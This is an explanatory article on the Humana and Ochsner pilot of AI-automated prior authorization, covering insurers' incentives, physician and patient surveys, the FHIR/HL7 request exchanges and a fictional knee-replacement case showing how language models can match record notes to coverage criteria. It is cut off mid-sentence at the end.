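# The Humana and Ochsner pilot of AI-automated prior authorization

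## What is prior authorization, and why do insurers and hospitals want to automate it?

In December 2026 the US health insurer Humana and Ochsner Health, a Louisiana system of hospitals and clinics, announced a pilot that uses artificial intelligence to automate most of the work of prior authorization. Prior authorization is the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for certain care. Parduhn (2026), in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, reported that Humana is already talking with other health systems that want the technology.

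Prior authorization requires doctors to ask a patient's insurer whether it will cover a drug, procedure or other service before they provide it (Fortune, 2025). Most routine visits need no approval, but surgery, hospital stays, imaging, specialty drugs and specialised equipment more often require it, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits in return for federal payment, made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024, more than one for every person enrolled, according to KFF figures reported by AJMC (2026).

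### One request, done by hand

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan has a badly worn knee. Her surgeon decides she needs a knee replacement and enters the order in the electronic health record, the software clinicians use to keep patient records and place orders.

Someone on the clinic's staff must now check whether her plan requires approval for this operation. The rules vary between insurers, can vary between plans from the same insurer, and change over time, so the staff member looks up the procedure's billing code on the insurer's website or phones the insurer. If the plan doesn't require approval, the clinic books the surgery; otherwise, it starts the paperwork.

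The insurer will judge the request against its coverage criteria, the written clinical conditions a patient must meet for the insurer to consider a service medically necessary. For a knee replacement, these might include an X-ray showing advanced arthritis, pain that limits walking, and a few months of physiotherapy or injections that did not help. The evidence probably exists but is rarely in one place. The X-ray report is in one part of the record, the physiotherapist may work for a different clinic, and the only mention of the failed injection could be half a sentence in a note from last spring. The staff member has to find all of it, copy it, and fill in the insurer's form.

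Some clinics then fax the request to the insurer. Others use a web portal, which usually means retyping details already in the health record. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that in a survey by AHIP, the insurers' trade association, doctors still manually handled 45% of requests for medical services and 47% of requests for prescription drugs.

At the insurer, an employee logs the request, confirms that the patient is a member and checks that the form is complete. A clinical reviewer, a nurse or doctor employed there, then checks the records against the criteria. If the records meet the criteria, the insurer approves the request and the clinic can go ahead. If the physiotherapy notes are missing, the insurer asks for them, the request goes back to the staff member, and the patient waits. If the reviewer concludes that the patient does not meet the criteria, the insurer denies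 the request. Her surgeon can ask for a "peer-to-peer" call with a doctor at the insurer, and the surgeon or the patient can appeal, which means formally asking for the decision to be reconsidered.

How long prior authorization takes depends a lot on when one starts counting. Humana states that since January 1, 2026 it has decided at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day. That figure excludes faxed requests, requests with missing documents such as physiotherapy notes, and the hours a clinic spends preparing a request before submission. If Humana's figure is right, much of the remaining delay for its members probably comes from putting the request together. That would help explain why the pilot places AI inside Ochsner's record system and prior authorization workflow, where staff do that work.

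### The insurer and the health system

Humana, based in Louisville, Kentucky, is mostly a Medicare company. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $129.7 billion and about 15 million medical plan members, including people with Medicaid, military and stand-alone drug coverage. Federal government contracts brought in 83% of its premiums and services revenue. Medicare Advantage plans sold to individuals accounted for 70% on their own, and plans for groups, such as an employer's retirees, accounted for another 7%.

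Humana's Medicare Advantage plans had 7 million members in March 2026, up 1.3 million in a year, according to *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026). That is 20% of the national market, second to UnitedHealth Group's 26%. Humana had about 194,000 individual Medicare Advantage members in Louisiana at the end of 2025. The two insurers are especially strong in that state, and together they hold 81% of Medicare Advantage enrolment in East Baton Rouge.

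Ochsner Health is a nonprofit care provider with 47 hospitals and more than 370 health and urgent care centres in Louisiana, Mississippi and the wider Gulf South. It has more than 40,000 staff, works with 5,000 employed and affiliated physicians, and treated more than 1.6 million people in 2025. Its electronic health record comes from Epic, a large US supplier of health record software. Although it is a nonprofit, Ochsner depends on insurers to pay for what its doctors do, and an insurer can refuse to pay if a clinic skips a required prior authorization.

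### Why a Medicare Advantage insurer checks care in advance

Parduhn (2026), in *Humana expects another year of Medicare Advantage membership growth in 2027*, noted that Humana's investors had worried in 2026 because more older people than expected were signing up. The worry makes more sense given how Medicare Advantage insurers make and lose money, even though extra customers are good news for most businesses.

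Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, generally pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays the insurer instead. Humana's annual report describes this as "usually a fixed payment per member per month". CMS adjusts the amount for each member's expected costs, based on demographic details and diagnoses, so a plan receives more for a person with heart failure than for a healthy person of the same age. But a knee replacement, for example, does not itself raise the payment. The insurer covers the operation from the payments it receives for all its members. If members' care costs less than those payments, the insurer keeps the difference, within federal limits, and if it costs more, the insurer takes the loss.

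Humana (2026) reported that its insurance business spent 91.2% of premiums on members' care in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects to spend about 92.75% for the full year. That leaves between $7 and $9 of every $100 in premiums for all other expenses and profit. Humana collected $122.8 billion in premiums in 2025, so spending one more percentage point on care would have cost it about $1.2 billion before tax, roughly the same as its net income of $1.19 billion that year.

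An insurer in that position has a reason to review expensive care before it happens, while its decision can still change what it spends. Humana saves money, at least in the short run, whenever a costly treatment does not take place, whether or not the patient needed it. This does not show that Humana tells its reviewers to refuse care. Traditional Medicare has no such middleman, and prior authorization is less common there.

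### What each side says for and against it

Insurers justify prior authorization as a way to control costs and keep patients safe. Kiplinger's *Humana to Cut Prior Authorizations for Medicare Advantage Plans by 2026* describes it as a widely used tool that helps plans contain costs and judge whether care is medically necessary, safe and cost effective. When Humana announced in July 2025 that it would require fewer approvals, it defended the remaining ones as checks that protect patients from unreviewed high-cost, high-risk treatment.

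This argument has some merit, because some operations do little good and a few do harm, and a second opinion is most useful before surgery. Refusing a request beforehand is also kinder than refusing to pay after treatment, when the patient might get the bill. Federal officials now make a similar case for traditional Medicare. In January 2026 they began a trial called WISeR, in which contractors in six states use AI to help review requests for selected services. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that officials think prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, and that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

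The cost argument is weaker if the savings are supposed to reach taxpayers. Freed and colleagues cite an estimate from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, that the government pays Medicare Advantage plans 14% more per person in 2026 than it would spend on similar people in traditional Medicare, or $76 billion more over the year. Humana says in its annual report that Medicare Advantage delivers care at a lower cost than the traditional programme. Both could be true if plans spend less on standard care and the difference goes to the insurer and to extras for members, such as dental cover.

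Doctors mostly talk about delay. The latest broad evidence is the American Medical Association's *AMA survey*, published by the largest US doctors' organisation. It covered 1,000 practising physicians in December 2025, 600 of them specialists and 400 in primary care, as the Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge* sets out. The main answers were:

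| What physicians reported | Share or average |
|---|---|
| Prior authorization delays necessary care | 95% |
| Patients abandon treatment because of it | 79% |
| It has led to a serious adverse event, such as hospitalization, permanent impairment or death | 26% |
| Requests completed each week | 40 |
| Physician and staff time each week | 13 hours |
| Employ staff who do nothing else | 40% |
| High or extremely high burden from Humana | 65% |

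The percentages are shares of doctors, not of patients or requests. The 26% means that about one doctor in four attributes at least one serious event to prior authorization, but it doesn't show how common such events are. The association also campaigns against the practice, and the doctors surveyed are the ones whose orders insurers question. The workload figures seem more reliable, since a practice has a fair idea of which staff it pays to handle requests. They work out to roughly 20 minutes per request. Humana's 65% was the second highest among the six insurers listed, behind UnitedHealthcare's 75%.

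Doctors also dispute that prior authorization saves money. In the same survey, 88% said it increases the overall use of health care, and 75% cited patients who first had to try a treatment that did not work. These are opinions rather than measurements, but an insurer could plausibly save on an expensive item and then lose some of the saving on extra visits.

Patients also report problems with prior authorization. KFF (2026) polled 1,426 US adults between January 13 and 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points for the full sample. About one in three insured adults called prior authorization a major burden. Asked to name the biggest burden in getting care apart from cost, 34% chose prior authorization and 19% chose getting appointments. Nearly half (47%) said an insurer had denied or delayed a service, treatment or medication for them in the past two years, as did 57% of people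 with a chronic condition.

The poll could not separate Medicare Advantage members from people in traditional Medicare, so it is only indirect evidence about Humana's main customers. KFF had also cautioned in its 2025 polling that insurers' administrative data show fewer delays and denials than people report, perhaps because some people misremember and others count refusals that the insurer later reversed. The two surveys are good evidence that prior authorization is slow and widely disliked, but they do not show whether it is worth having, because neither measured the useless or harmful treatments that reviews prevented.

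### Which parts are paperwork and which are judgement

In June 2025 dozens of insurers, including Humana, pledged to cut back and speed up prior authorization. TechTarget reported that they promised to answer at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time. Nurses reading charts probably could not work that fast, so the promise more or less commits insurers to software. The American Medical Association's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* checks progress on earlier commitments that insurers made in 2018, and reports that only 33% of the physicians surveyed thought the new pledge would make a meaningful difference.

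Hospitals want to automate prior authorization to save staff time. In an Ochsner Health announcement, Deborah Simonson, Ochsner's chief pharmacy officer, said a different AI tool relieves nurses and pharmacists of paperwork that keeps them "in front of screens instead of patients".

Some steps are safer to automate than others. In the knee case, much of the work is clerical and needs almost no medical training: looking up whether the plan requires approval, finding the X-ray report, copying details into the form, sending it, and checking for an answer. Other steps call for clinical judgement, such as the surgeon's decision to order the operation. The insurer's reviewer also has to decide whether six weeks of physiotherapy, stopped because it hurt too much, counts as failed treatment, or whether a patient who misses one criterion should have the operation anyway.

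Some companies use this distinction to decide what to automate. Becker's Payer Issues' *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers* describes a product from Optum, a UnitedHealth Group company, that pulls the relevant clinical information from a doctor's records and presents it to a human reviewer. Most insurers using it have started by leaving the decision to the reviewer. Optum says it will automate approvals but never denials. Such a rule makes sense because a wrong denial keeps a patient from needed care, while a wrong approval usually just costs the insurer money, though it can also expose a patient to unnecessary treatment.

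Clerical and clinical work are harder to separate in practice than they sound. Finding the sentences in a long record that bear on a criterion takes some medical judgment, and clerical mistakes have clinical consequences. If the software or a tired staff member misses the note about the failed injection, the reviewer will conclude that the patient has not tried injections and may deny her request, even though the reviewer judged the available records correctly.

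## What did Humana and Ochsner announce, and what had they already built?

The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported the pilot on December 4, 2026, in a short article by Parduhn. The pilot uses AI inside Ochsner's electronic health record and in its staff's prior authorization workflow to "largely automate" the request process.

"Request process" most naturally means the clinic's work up to sending the request, not Humana's decision on it. In the knee replacement case, software at Ochsner could find the X-ray report and the note about the failed injection, complete the form and send it within a minute. A nurse at Humana could then read it the next morning, or Humana's software could approve it immediately. Either would fit the announcement. The first mainly saves Ochsner's staff time, while the second also removes the human reviewer from some decisions.

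Searches in early December 2026 found no press release from either company and no other coverage. They also did not establish which services and which Humana members the pilot covers, when it started, who supplied the software, what results it has had, or whether a person or a program makes the final decision. The companies' earlier work is much better documented. Humana, Ochsner and Epic have worked together on prior authorization since 2021, and some of what they built is close to what the announcement describes.

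### From the first connection to automatic approvals

In March 2021, Humana and Epic named Ochsner as one of the first health systems that would handle prior authorization inside the electronic health record. The two companies had already been exchanging data for 18 months. According to Humana and Epic's *Epic and Humana Deliver on Commitment to Enhance Connectivity and Collaboration*, they had shared clinical data on more than half a million Humana members in the first stage of their work. Over 50,000 clinicians and other providers had also used a tool that shows a patient's drug coverage as they prescribe.

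The companies planned to add automated prior authorization next. A clinician ordering a procedure would get Humana's answer on the same screen. The companies also planned to show clinicians information Humana held about a patient, such as overdue preventive care or a history of not taking prescribed medication. They gave no results for authorizations at the time.

Humana and Ochsner are connected through Epic's Payer Platform, which carries records and requests between health systems and insurers. The connection matters for the later AI work because software that can find a physiotherapy note still needs a way to send it to the insurer.

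By June 2024, Ochsner's staff no longer needed to log in to insurers' websites, and the health system received automatic approval about half the time for "a select list of procedures", according to Philip Oravetz, its chief population health officer. He was speaking on *AMA Update*, a programme of the American Medical Association, as reported in *With the EHR, half of prior authorizations get instant approval* (Zarefsky, 2024). He said insurers now evaluated requests without an instant approval in hours, rather than days or weeks. He also said that denials often result from missing documentation, which staff could now send straight from the record, either with the request or as soon as they learned what the insurer wanted.

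Those are useful gains if they hold up, but they come from an executive describing Ochsner's own project, with no comparison group. The time saved was also small for a system that works with thousands of doctors. Oravetz said the new process had saved "hundreds of hours" of staff time by mid-2024. In the American Medical Association's survey, prior authorization takes an average of 13 hours a week for each doctor, or close to 700 hours a year, so the saving was perhaps as much as the yearly burden of one or two doctors. Oravetz expected it to grow into the thousands of hours.

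Oravetz also said it would be no surprise if Ochsner's process were standard practice nationwide by mid-2025. That did not happen, and in mid-2026 most of Ochsner's own authorizations still did not use the process.

Humana was meanwhile automating its own side of prior authorization. Radiology Business reported that the insurer began using software from Cohere Health, a company that automates prior authorization for insurers, in 2021. Humana started with musculoskeletal services in 12 states, expanded to all 50 states in 2022, and later added heart, surgical, imaging and sleep services. Cohere Health (2024) also announced that clinics could send it requests from inside their health records, through Epic's Payer Platform. These reports don't identify the supplier of the December pilot, but they show that Humana had used such software for several years before it announced any use of AI at Ochsner's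 end. Ochsner had some experience too. Ochsner Health announced that it had spent 18 months helping the company Latent Health develop an AI tool for drug authorizations.

### Why "half" and "30%" measure different things

Published figures for Ochsner's progress before the pilot seem to conflict. The 2024 figure is about half. Epic's *Providers and Health Plans Connect to Fast Track Prior Authorization* gives a slightly higher one, crediting Ochsner and Humana with completing 53% of prior authorizations "instantly and automatically". In mid-2026, TechTarget's *Prior authorization automation hinges on human connection* reported that Ochsner did only about 30% of its Humana authorizations electronically, which could be misread as a decline.

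The explanation is mostly that each figure leaves out some requests. In the AMA podcast *How to speed up your prior authorization process using electronic health records*, Oravetz said that "about half" applied to a subset of requests that Ochsner had defined in its early pilots. In another description of the same work, Epic likewise limits the 53% to "in-scope services". Zarefsky does not tie the 2024 figure to one insurer, but the two numbers are close enough that they probably describe the same project.

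| Figure | What it counts | Out of which requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half (2024) | Automatic approvals | A select list of procedures | Zarefsky |
| 53% (undated) | Authorizations completed instantly and automatically | Humana requests for in-scope services | Epic |
| 30% (mid-2026) | Authorizations "electronically done" | Ochsner's Humana authorizations | TechTarget |
| 28% (mid-2026) | Same | Ochsner's UnitedHealthcare authorizations | TechTarget |
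| 18% (mid-2026) | Same | Ochsner's Louisiana Blue authorizations | TechTarget |

Suppose Ochsner needs 1,000 authorizations from Humana. If "electronically done" means sent through the record, 300 requests go that way and staff handle the other 700 by web portal, fax or phone. If software approves half of the 300, it approves 150, or 15% of the total. This is only an illustration, because it applies a 2024 rate to 2026 and assumes that the electronic requests are the ones on the select list.

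"Electronically done" could also mean completed with no manual step. In that case software completed 300 of the 1,000 requests, and at a 53% success rate the list would have to cover about 570 of them. That system would be far more advanced than the first reading implies. On either reading, roughly 700 of every 1,000 requests still needed manual work five years after Humana and Epic first named Ochsner.

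Ochsner's work with Louisiana Blue, a large insurer in the state, also succeeded but had limited reach. *Improving Turnaround Times Through Integrated Prior Authorization Workflows* (2026), a case study by the health technology research firm KLAS Research, describes how Ochsner's main New Orleans hospital, Louisiana Blue and Epic replaced paper authorization letters. The insurer's letter now arrives in the health record with the decision, so nobody has to scan and file it, and the patient gets a copy in MyChart, Epic's patient app. KLAS credits the project with instant decisions "for most cases", but only 18% of Ochsner's Louisiana Blue authorizations were electronic at around the same time. Both can be true if "most cases" means most of the requests that used the new process.

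Any success rate Humana publishes for the new pilot will have the same problem. A pilot that starts with simple, common procedures can have a high success rate while most of the work is still not automated. As it adds harder procedures, its rate may fall even as it helps more patients.

### What Ochsner wanted next

Amy Trainor, Ochsner's chief information officer, told TechTarget that about 80% of its prior authorizations "should be automated", with the rest handled by people and occasionally on paper. She hoped that new connections between health records and insurers would raise the share sent electronically into the 80% range. The two goals differ because a person can still spend half an hour preparing a request that is sent electronically. Electronic submission is the easier goal, but its share was only 30% even for the best of the three insurers.

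Some of the gap should close without AI. Federal rules require many insurers to offer standard electronic connections by January 1, 2027, and Trainor expected these to cover 50% to 60% of Ochsner's authorizations right away. That would roughly double the electronic share if staff use the connections and they work as intended. The remaining 20 or 30 percentage points would have to come from insurers and plans that the rules don't apply to.

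Trainor had also run into a problem with the outside companies that insurers often hire to review certain requests. Those companies may not be on the same platform as the insurer, so Ochsner could have a working link to an insurer and still be unable to use it for a request that an outside company handles. TechTarget reported that the new rules would require those companies to connect as well.

Cost also slowed the work. Trainor called it "a big investment" for a nonprofit that has to weigh it against other tools for its doctors and staff. Ochsner had invested in it for four years, largely on its own. The time saved on each electronic request is modest, averaging 14 minutes according to the CAQH Index, an industry measure of administrative work cited by TechTarget.

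Trainor described AI as the last step, to follow once hospitals and insurers were comfortable with electronic requests. AI agents could then, she said, find the relevant information in a patient's record and package it for the insurer. In the knee case, a staff member does this by searching for the physiotherapy notes, and a faster connection does not shorten that search. Trainor's description is close to what Humana and Ochsner announced a few months later, which suggests that the pilot continues an existing plan and that Ochsner did not wait for the electronic share to reach 80% before starting it.

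### The federal initiative and Epic's instant check

In May 2026, CMS (2026) named Ochsner as one of 29 early adopters in the Electronic Prior Authorization Acceleration initiative, a voluntary programme to get electronic requests working in practice before the January deadline. Epic also joined, as did other health systems and suppliers of health records. CMS listed Humana as one of nine insurers already committed. The participants are to build electronic requests into the software clinicians already use, reduce the use of faxes and portals, make it easier to see where a request stands, and fix failed handovers between systems.

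The pledge they signed, which appears in CMS's *Additional Use Case*, commits them to go "beyond minimum compliance requirements" and make "measurable improvements". It sets no numerical target against which to judge those improvements.

Trainor still thought the initiative was helping, because staff at hospitals, insurers and software companies share a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where they can find the person at another organisation who can fix a problem. Before that, Trainor told TechTarget, "the right people wouldn't know who to connect with". She also said that accountability was speeding things up, because earlier efforts came with no mandates or requirements. That accountability probably comes more from the federal deadline than from the pledge. Humana and Ochsner needed less help than most in finding the right contacts, because they had worked together for five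 years.

In August, Epic introduced a tool that tells clinicians at once whether an insurer requires prior authorization. Hughes (2026), in *Epic debuts instant prior authorization checks at 4 health systems*, reported that Ochsner was among the first to adopt it, along with Froedtert ThedaCare Health, Denver Health and Summit Health. According to Epic's announcement, health systems had previously relied on their own lists of insurers' requirements, which take time to maintain and cause delays when they go out of date. Now a clinician placing an order, or a staff member about to book an appointment, can have Epic's software query the insurer's system directly. If the plan requires no approval, treatment can go ahead.

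The check relies on the insurer's data. Ryan Bohochik, a vice president at Epic, told Axios that the software repeats its query as the treatment date approaches, in case the rules have changed, but that accurate answers depend on insurers "doing the work on their side". Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* points out that insurers have long struggled to keep even their directories of doctors up to date. A wrong "no approval needed" could be worse than no answer, because the clinic might go ahead with treatment and then find that the insurer refuses to pay.

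At launch, the tool also stopped after the first step. It did not gather the documents that show a treatment is medically necessary or send them to the insurer. For the woman with the bad knee, the clinic would learn within seconds that her plan requires approval, and a staff member would then search her record much as before.

It might not have done even that for a Humana member. The insurers live at launch were UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health, a smaller Wisconsin plan. Another sixteen were testing the connection, but Epic did not name them. Ochsner's authorizations with Humana had developed on the older Payer Platform connection. The August launch is therefore weak evidence about the Humana pilot, even though both involved Ochsner and Epic's software.

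Epic had AI in mind for the missing steps. In Fierce Healthcare's *Four health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health, go live*, Bohochik described AI that runs in the health system's software, interprets what the insurer sends back, and searches the patient's record to see whether it meets the requirements. He expected that people would eventually review only the toughest cases. By the end of the summer, both Ochsner's chief information officer and a senior figure at Epic, its record supplier, had publicly described AI that would prepare requests from the record. The December announcement added that an insurer and a health system were trying it out.

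### Did Humana keep its promises of July 2025?

An insurer can also reduce the work of prior authorization by requiring fewer approvals. In July 2025 Humana promised to do this and to answer requests faster. Fortune reported that Humana presented its promises as building on commitments that insurers' trade associations had recently announced. Humana set dates for four of its promises and in 2026 published its own account of how they were going.

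| Promise in July 2025 | Humana's account in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eliminate about one third of prior authorizations for outpatient services by January 1, 2026 | Removed requirements for more than 340 billing codes across 2024 and 2025, equal to about one third of authorizations for outpatient diagnostic services |
| Decide at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day by January 1, 2026 | Has done so since that date |
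| Launch a national "gold card" programme in 2026, which exempts doctors with good records from some requirements | "Will launch" in 2026 |
| Publish rates of approval, denial and approval after appeal, and average decision times, in 2026 | Has published them |

Humana first promised to eliminate a third of prior authorizations for outpatient services, meaning care without a hospital admission, which includes many operations and treatments as well as tests. The later account covers only diagnostic services. If tests made up half of all outpatient authorizations, for example, a third of them would be only a sixth of the total. The later account also counts requirements that Humana removed in 2024, before it made the promise. Every example Humana gave in July 2025 was a diagnostic service (colonoscopies, heart ultrasounds, and some CT and MRI scans), so it may have meant only tests all along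 and worded the promise loosely. But Humana has not shown that it eliminated a third of outpatient authorizations.

Humana reports that it is meeting the 95% target but gives no data to support this. It sets the figure beside an earlier rate of "more than 85%", but the earlier rate was for outpatient procedures and the newer one is for complete electronic requests. Some or all of the apparent ten-point improvement could therefore come from counting different requests. About 30% of Humana authorizations at Ochsner were electronic in mid-2026, so the target might cover fewer than a third of them, or more if Humana counts requests typed into a web portal as electronic.

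Humana had apparently not started the gold card programme by spring 2026, because an account that mentions progress up to April still describes it as a future plan. Humana may have started it since. The promise Humana most clearly reports having kept is to publish figures. This matters because outsiders can use the published rates of denial and of approval after appeal to check the company's other claims.

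In July 2025, Humana also committed to helping more doctors and their staff submit prior authorization requests from the software they already use. It set no numerical target or deadline, but the Ochsner pilot serves this commitment more directly than Humana's others.

If Humana keeps removing prior authorization requirements, the share of the pilot's requests that goes through automatically could fall even while the software improves. Automation can itself lead an insurer to consider removing requirements. Sarah Dencker of Network Health told Axios that connecting to Epic's check had pushed the insurer to ask whether each service should "come off the prior auth list." The best candidates for removal are services that an insurer nearly always approves, and the best candidates for a gold card are doctors whose requests nearly always pass. Software can approve those same requests most easily,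 so removing them would leave the pilot with harder requests on average.

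## How does a request get from the medical record to a decision, and what can AI do along the way?

Two computer systems that use the same format can do much of the work of moving a request from a clinic to an insurer by following a set of rules, without AI. AI becomes useful when the evidence is in a doctor's free-text notes.

The common format is FHIR, which federal rules require for electronic prior authorization. CMS's *Prior Authorization Application Programming Interface Workflow* describes it as a standard for exchanging health information between systems "regardless of how it is stored in those systems". FHIR divides a medical record into small labelled pieces, such as a patient, an order or an insurance policy. A system that receives an order can then pick out the operation without anyone retyping it. Systems exchange these pieces through an API, a defined way for one system to request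 data or an action from another.

HL7 is the standards organisation that publishes FHIR, and HL7's *Da Vinci* guides explain how clinics and insurers can use it for prior authorization. They split the job into three exchanges:

| Exchange | Clinic's system sends | Insurer's system returns |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage Requirements Discovery (the coverage check) | The order, with details of the patient, clinician and insurance | Whether the plan covers the service, and whether it requires approval or documents |
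| Documentation Templates and Rules (the form) | A request for the insurer's form | The questions, with rules for answering them from the record |
| Prior Authorization Support (the request) | The formal request and the completed form | A decision, or a request for more information |

Federal rules require many insurers to offer an API for these tasks, but CMS only recommends the three guides. No public account of the Humana and Ochsner pilot says whether it uses them. The two companies built their earlier automation on Epic's Payer Platform, and the pilot may use it too. Humana does handle FHIR requests elsewhere. *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians* (Pennic, 2026) reported in November on Humana's work with athenahealth, another vendor of health record software.

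### Does the order need approval?

When the surgeon treating the woman with the worn knee signs the order for a knee replacement, the signature triggers the coverage check. HL7 lists six events that can trigger the check, including booking an appointment, admitting a patient and discharging one. According to *Painting a Fuller Picture*, a 2025 slide deck by Epic developers Sevcik and Hendrich, Epic's software runs the check automatically when a clinician signs an order or someone books an appointment. Office staff can also run it by hand.

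The insurer's system looks up the woman's plan and its rules, and can retrieve more data from her record if needed. It then attaches its answer to the order. The answer states whether the plan covers the operation, whether the clinic must get approval, and whether it must supply documents. It also includes the date and a reference number. HL7 forbids insurers from using the check to send staff to a web portal to start the authorization.

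HL7 specifies that this check is fully automated, so no one at the insurer takes part. If the software cannot give guidance without human input, it must give none. The reply also has to come quickly, so HL7 accepts "more information needed" as a valid answer.

Any answer at this stage is provisional because an order contains less information than a formal request. The surgeon may have ordered a right knee replacement without specifying the billing codes, so the insurer's system has to infer them. HL7 lets the insurer attach conditions to its answer, such as requiring approval only if the surgeon is outside the plan's network. If the clinic later intends to bill for something different, it can still send an ordinary request.

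The guide allows an insurer to return an authorization number during the coverage check itself, and HL7's sample message shows a covered order whose prior authorization is already "satisfied". HL7 also advises insurers to take whatever they can from the record at this point, and to use a form only for what a computer cannot retrieve. This could work well for a scan that depends on a diagnosis and a date, but it probably would not be enough for a knee replacement, where much of the case for surgery is in the notes.

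An insurer can also use the coverage check to give advice, such as proposing a cheaper drug in place of a brand-name one or suggesting that the doctor order a blood test alongside a medicine. This lets the insurer influence treatment while the doctor is still choosing it, which could be helpful if the cheaper option is just as good, but unwelcome otherwise. HL7 warns that users "will quickly learn to ignore" alerts that do not help them.

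### What must the clinic show?

If the insurer wants documents, the clinic's software fetches a form. The form comes with short programs in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a language for precise queries of medical data. In HL7's standard, these programs fill in answers from the record. One query might look for a diagnosis code for arthritis in the right knee, and another for the date of the latest knee X-ray. The same query on the same record always gives the same result, and an engineer can read the code to see how it reached that result.

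The form lets an insurer get information from a patient's record, so HL7 limits what it can collect. Its queries may retrieve only what is relevant to the documentation the insurer requires. Forms may not contain hidden questions that software fills from the record, so staff can see what they are about to share. In HL7's sequence, a person completes and verifies the form before it is sent.

An insurer can send the whole form at once or a few questions at a time. HL7 calls the second kind an adaptive form, and the insurer's system chooses its next questions based on the answers so far. For example, the next question would be about how well a steroid injection worked if the patient has had one, and might be about physiotherapy if not. HL7 recommends adaptive forms only when the logic for choosing questions is too complex to send with the form or when the insurer cannot disclose it. A clinic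 using an adaptive form may therefore never see all the rules it has to satisfy.

Adaptive forms can also end the process early. If the answers meet the insurer's requirements, the last question must be whether the user wants the authorization number. The clinic can then skip the formal request.

### Sending the request

Otherwise the clinic's software sends the insurer the order, the patient's details and the completed form in one bundle. Some systems convert the bundle on the way into X12 278, an older electronic format that federal rules require for prior authorization. According to HL7, federal officials announced in February 2024 that they would stop enforcing that requirement for organisations that use the new FHIR connections. The clinic can later check on, change or cancel the request. If the insurer needs more evidence, it can send a link to another form, which the clinic fills in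 with the same tools.

According to Sevcik and Hendrich's slides, Epic's software can start an electronic request "without user intervention". So a signed order could, in principle, start the whole sequence without anyone at the clinic pressing a button, at least when the form has no open questions.

Then the insurer has to decide. HL7's diagram shows this step as a box labelled "Prior Auth processor", and the guides cover the messages that go in and out of it. The insurer chooses how to make the decision, which may involve a list of rules, an AI system, a nurse reviewing the records, or some mixture. A hospital could implement all three exchanges perfectly and still wait days for a nurse's review.

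Epic planned to support version 2.1 of the guides from February 2026. HL7 has since published version 2.2, the version described here, so some of these features may not have reached Ochsner yet.

### What fixed rules miss

Suppose the woman's plan requires approval for a knee replacement without an overnight stay, and the insurer applies four criteria. The criteria below and her medical record are fictional, and Humana's rules may differ.

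Her surgeon wrote in November:

> R knee worse since summer. Stops at the end of her street now, has given up the stairs at church. Wants to go ahead.

Her family doctor had written in March, in a note mostly about blood pressure:

> Refilled lisinopril. R knee injected 3 wks ago, good for ten days then back to where it was.

| Criterion | Evidence in her record | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
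| Arthritis in the knee the surgeon will replace | A diagnosis code for the right knee | A fixed rule |
| An X-ray from the past 12 months showing severe arthritis | The radiologist's report: "severe joint space loss, right" | A fixed rule finds the report and its date, and a language model interprets the wording |
| Pain that limits walking | "Stops at the end of her street now" | A language model |
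| An injection, or 12 weeks of physiotherapy, in the past year without lasting relief | A billing record of the injection, and "good for ten days then back to where it was" | A fixed rule finds the injection, and a language model finds out how it went |

CQL can confirm the diagnosis, locate the X-ray and, if Ochsner gave the injection, find the code it billed. But no code records that the relief lasted ten days. A keyword search would not help much either. Searching for "injection" would miss "injected", and in another patient's file it would turn up "discussed injection, patient declined".

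Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are good at checking a medical record against coverage criteria. A typical design works through the criteria one at a time. Because a long record may hold hundreds of notes, software first collects the passages that seem relevant to a criterion. It then gives the model the criterion and those passages, with instructions to answer "met", "not met" or "no evidence either way" and to quote the exact sentence it relied on. An ordinary program can then check that the sentence appears in the record and that the note is recent enough.

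The last check takes little effort and is worth having because language models sometimes make up quotations. It doesn't catch a real sentence that the model has misread. If the March note had been about the left knee, the quotation would still pass. A person who sees the quotation next to the criterion can notice such an error in a few seconds, which is the main reason to require citations. Without a citation, the staff member would have to search the record again to check the answer, and would save very little time.

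Once the software has an answer and a quotation for each criterion, the other tasks are fairly easy. It can fill in the rest of the form, or write a covering letter for an insurer that still wants one. It can list the criteria for which it found no evidence, so that staff can look for it before sending the request. At the insurer's end, similar software can reduce a long file to a page of criteria and quotations for the clinical reviewer, but a reviewer who reads only that page won't see anything the software missed.

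Some of this is already on sale. In its slides, Epic mentions AI tools that "help providers populate responses" on the form but doesn't explain how they work. Ochsner has the drug authorization tool it helped Latent Health develop. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Ochsner was also the first health system to use an Epic product for office visits that draws on patient records. Nobody has publicly connected either product to the Humana pilot.

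AI can also work on the criteria. Insurers have mostly written them for people to read, and someone has to turn them into questions and logic before the exchanges can use them. Becker's Payer Issues reported that Optum uses AI to "digitize payer rules" as well as to extract evidence. A mistake at that stage could do more damage than misreading one patient's note. If the software turned "an injection, or 12 weeks of physiotherapy" into "an injection and 12 weeks of physiotherapy", every patient who had tried only one would fail the criterion.

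### One request approved and another held back

The woman's file is complete. A staff member at the clinic opens the form, sees four answers with their sources, confirms them and sends the request. The insurer's software checks the answers against the criteria. All four pass, so it returns an authorization number, which appears on the order. The clinic can book the operation that afternoon. This is an automatic approval, meaning that no human at the insurer reviewed the request.

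The insurer's software only had to compare four answers with four rules. The language model had done the harder work of producing those answers at the hospital, and the staff member had checked them. If both were wrong about the injection, the insurer would approve the operation based on a false answer, unless it also examined the notes.

Her neighbour needs the same operation. Her diagnosis, X-ray and walking are much the same, but she has never had an injection, and her surgeon's note has only this about other treatment:

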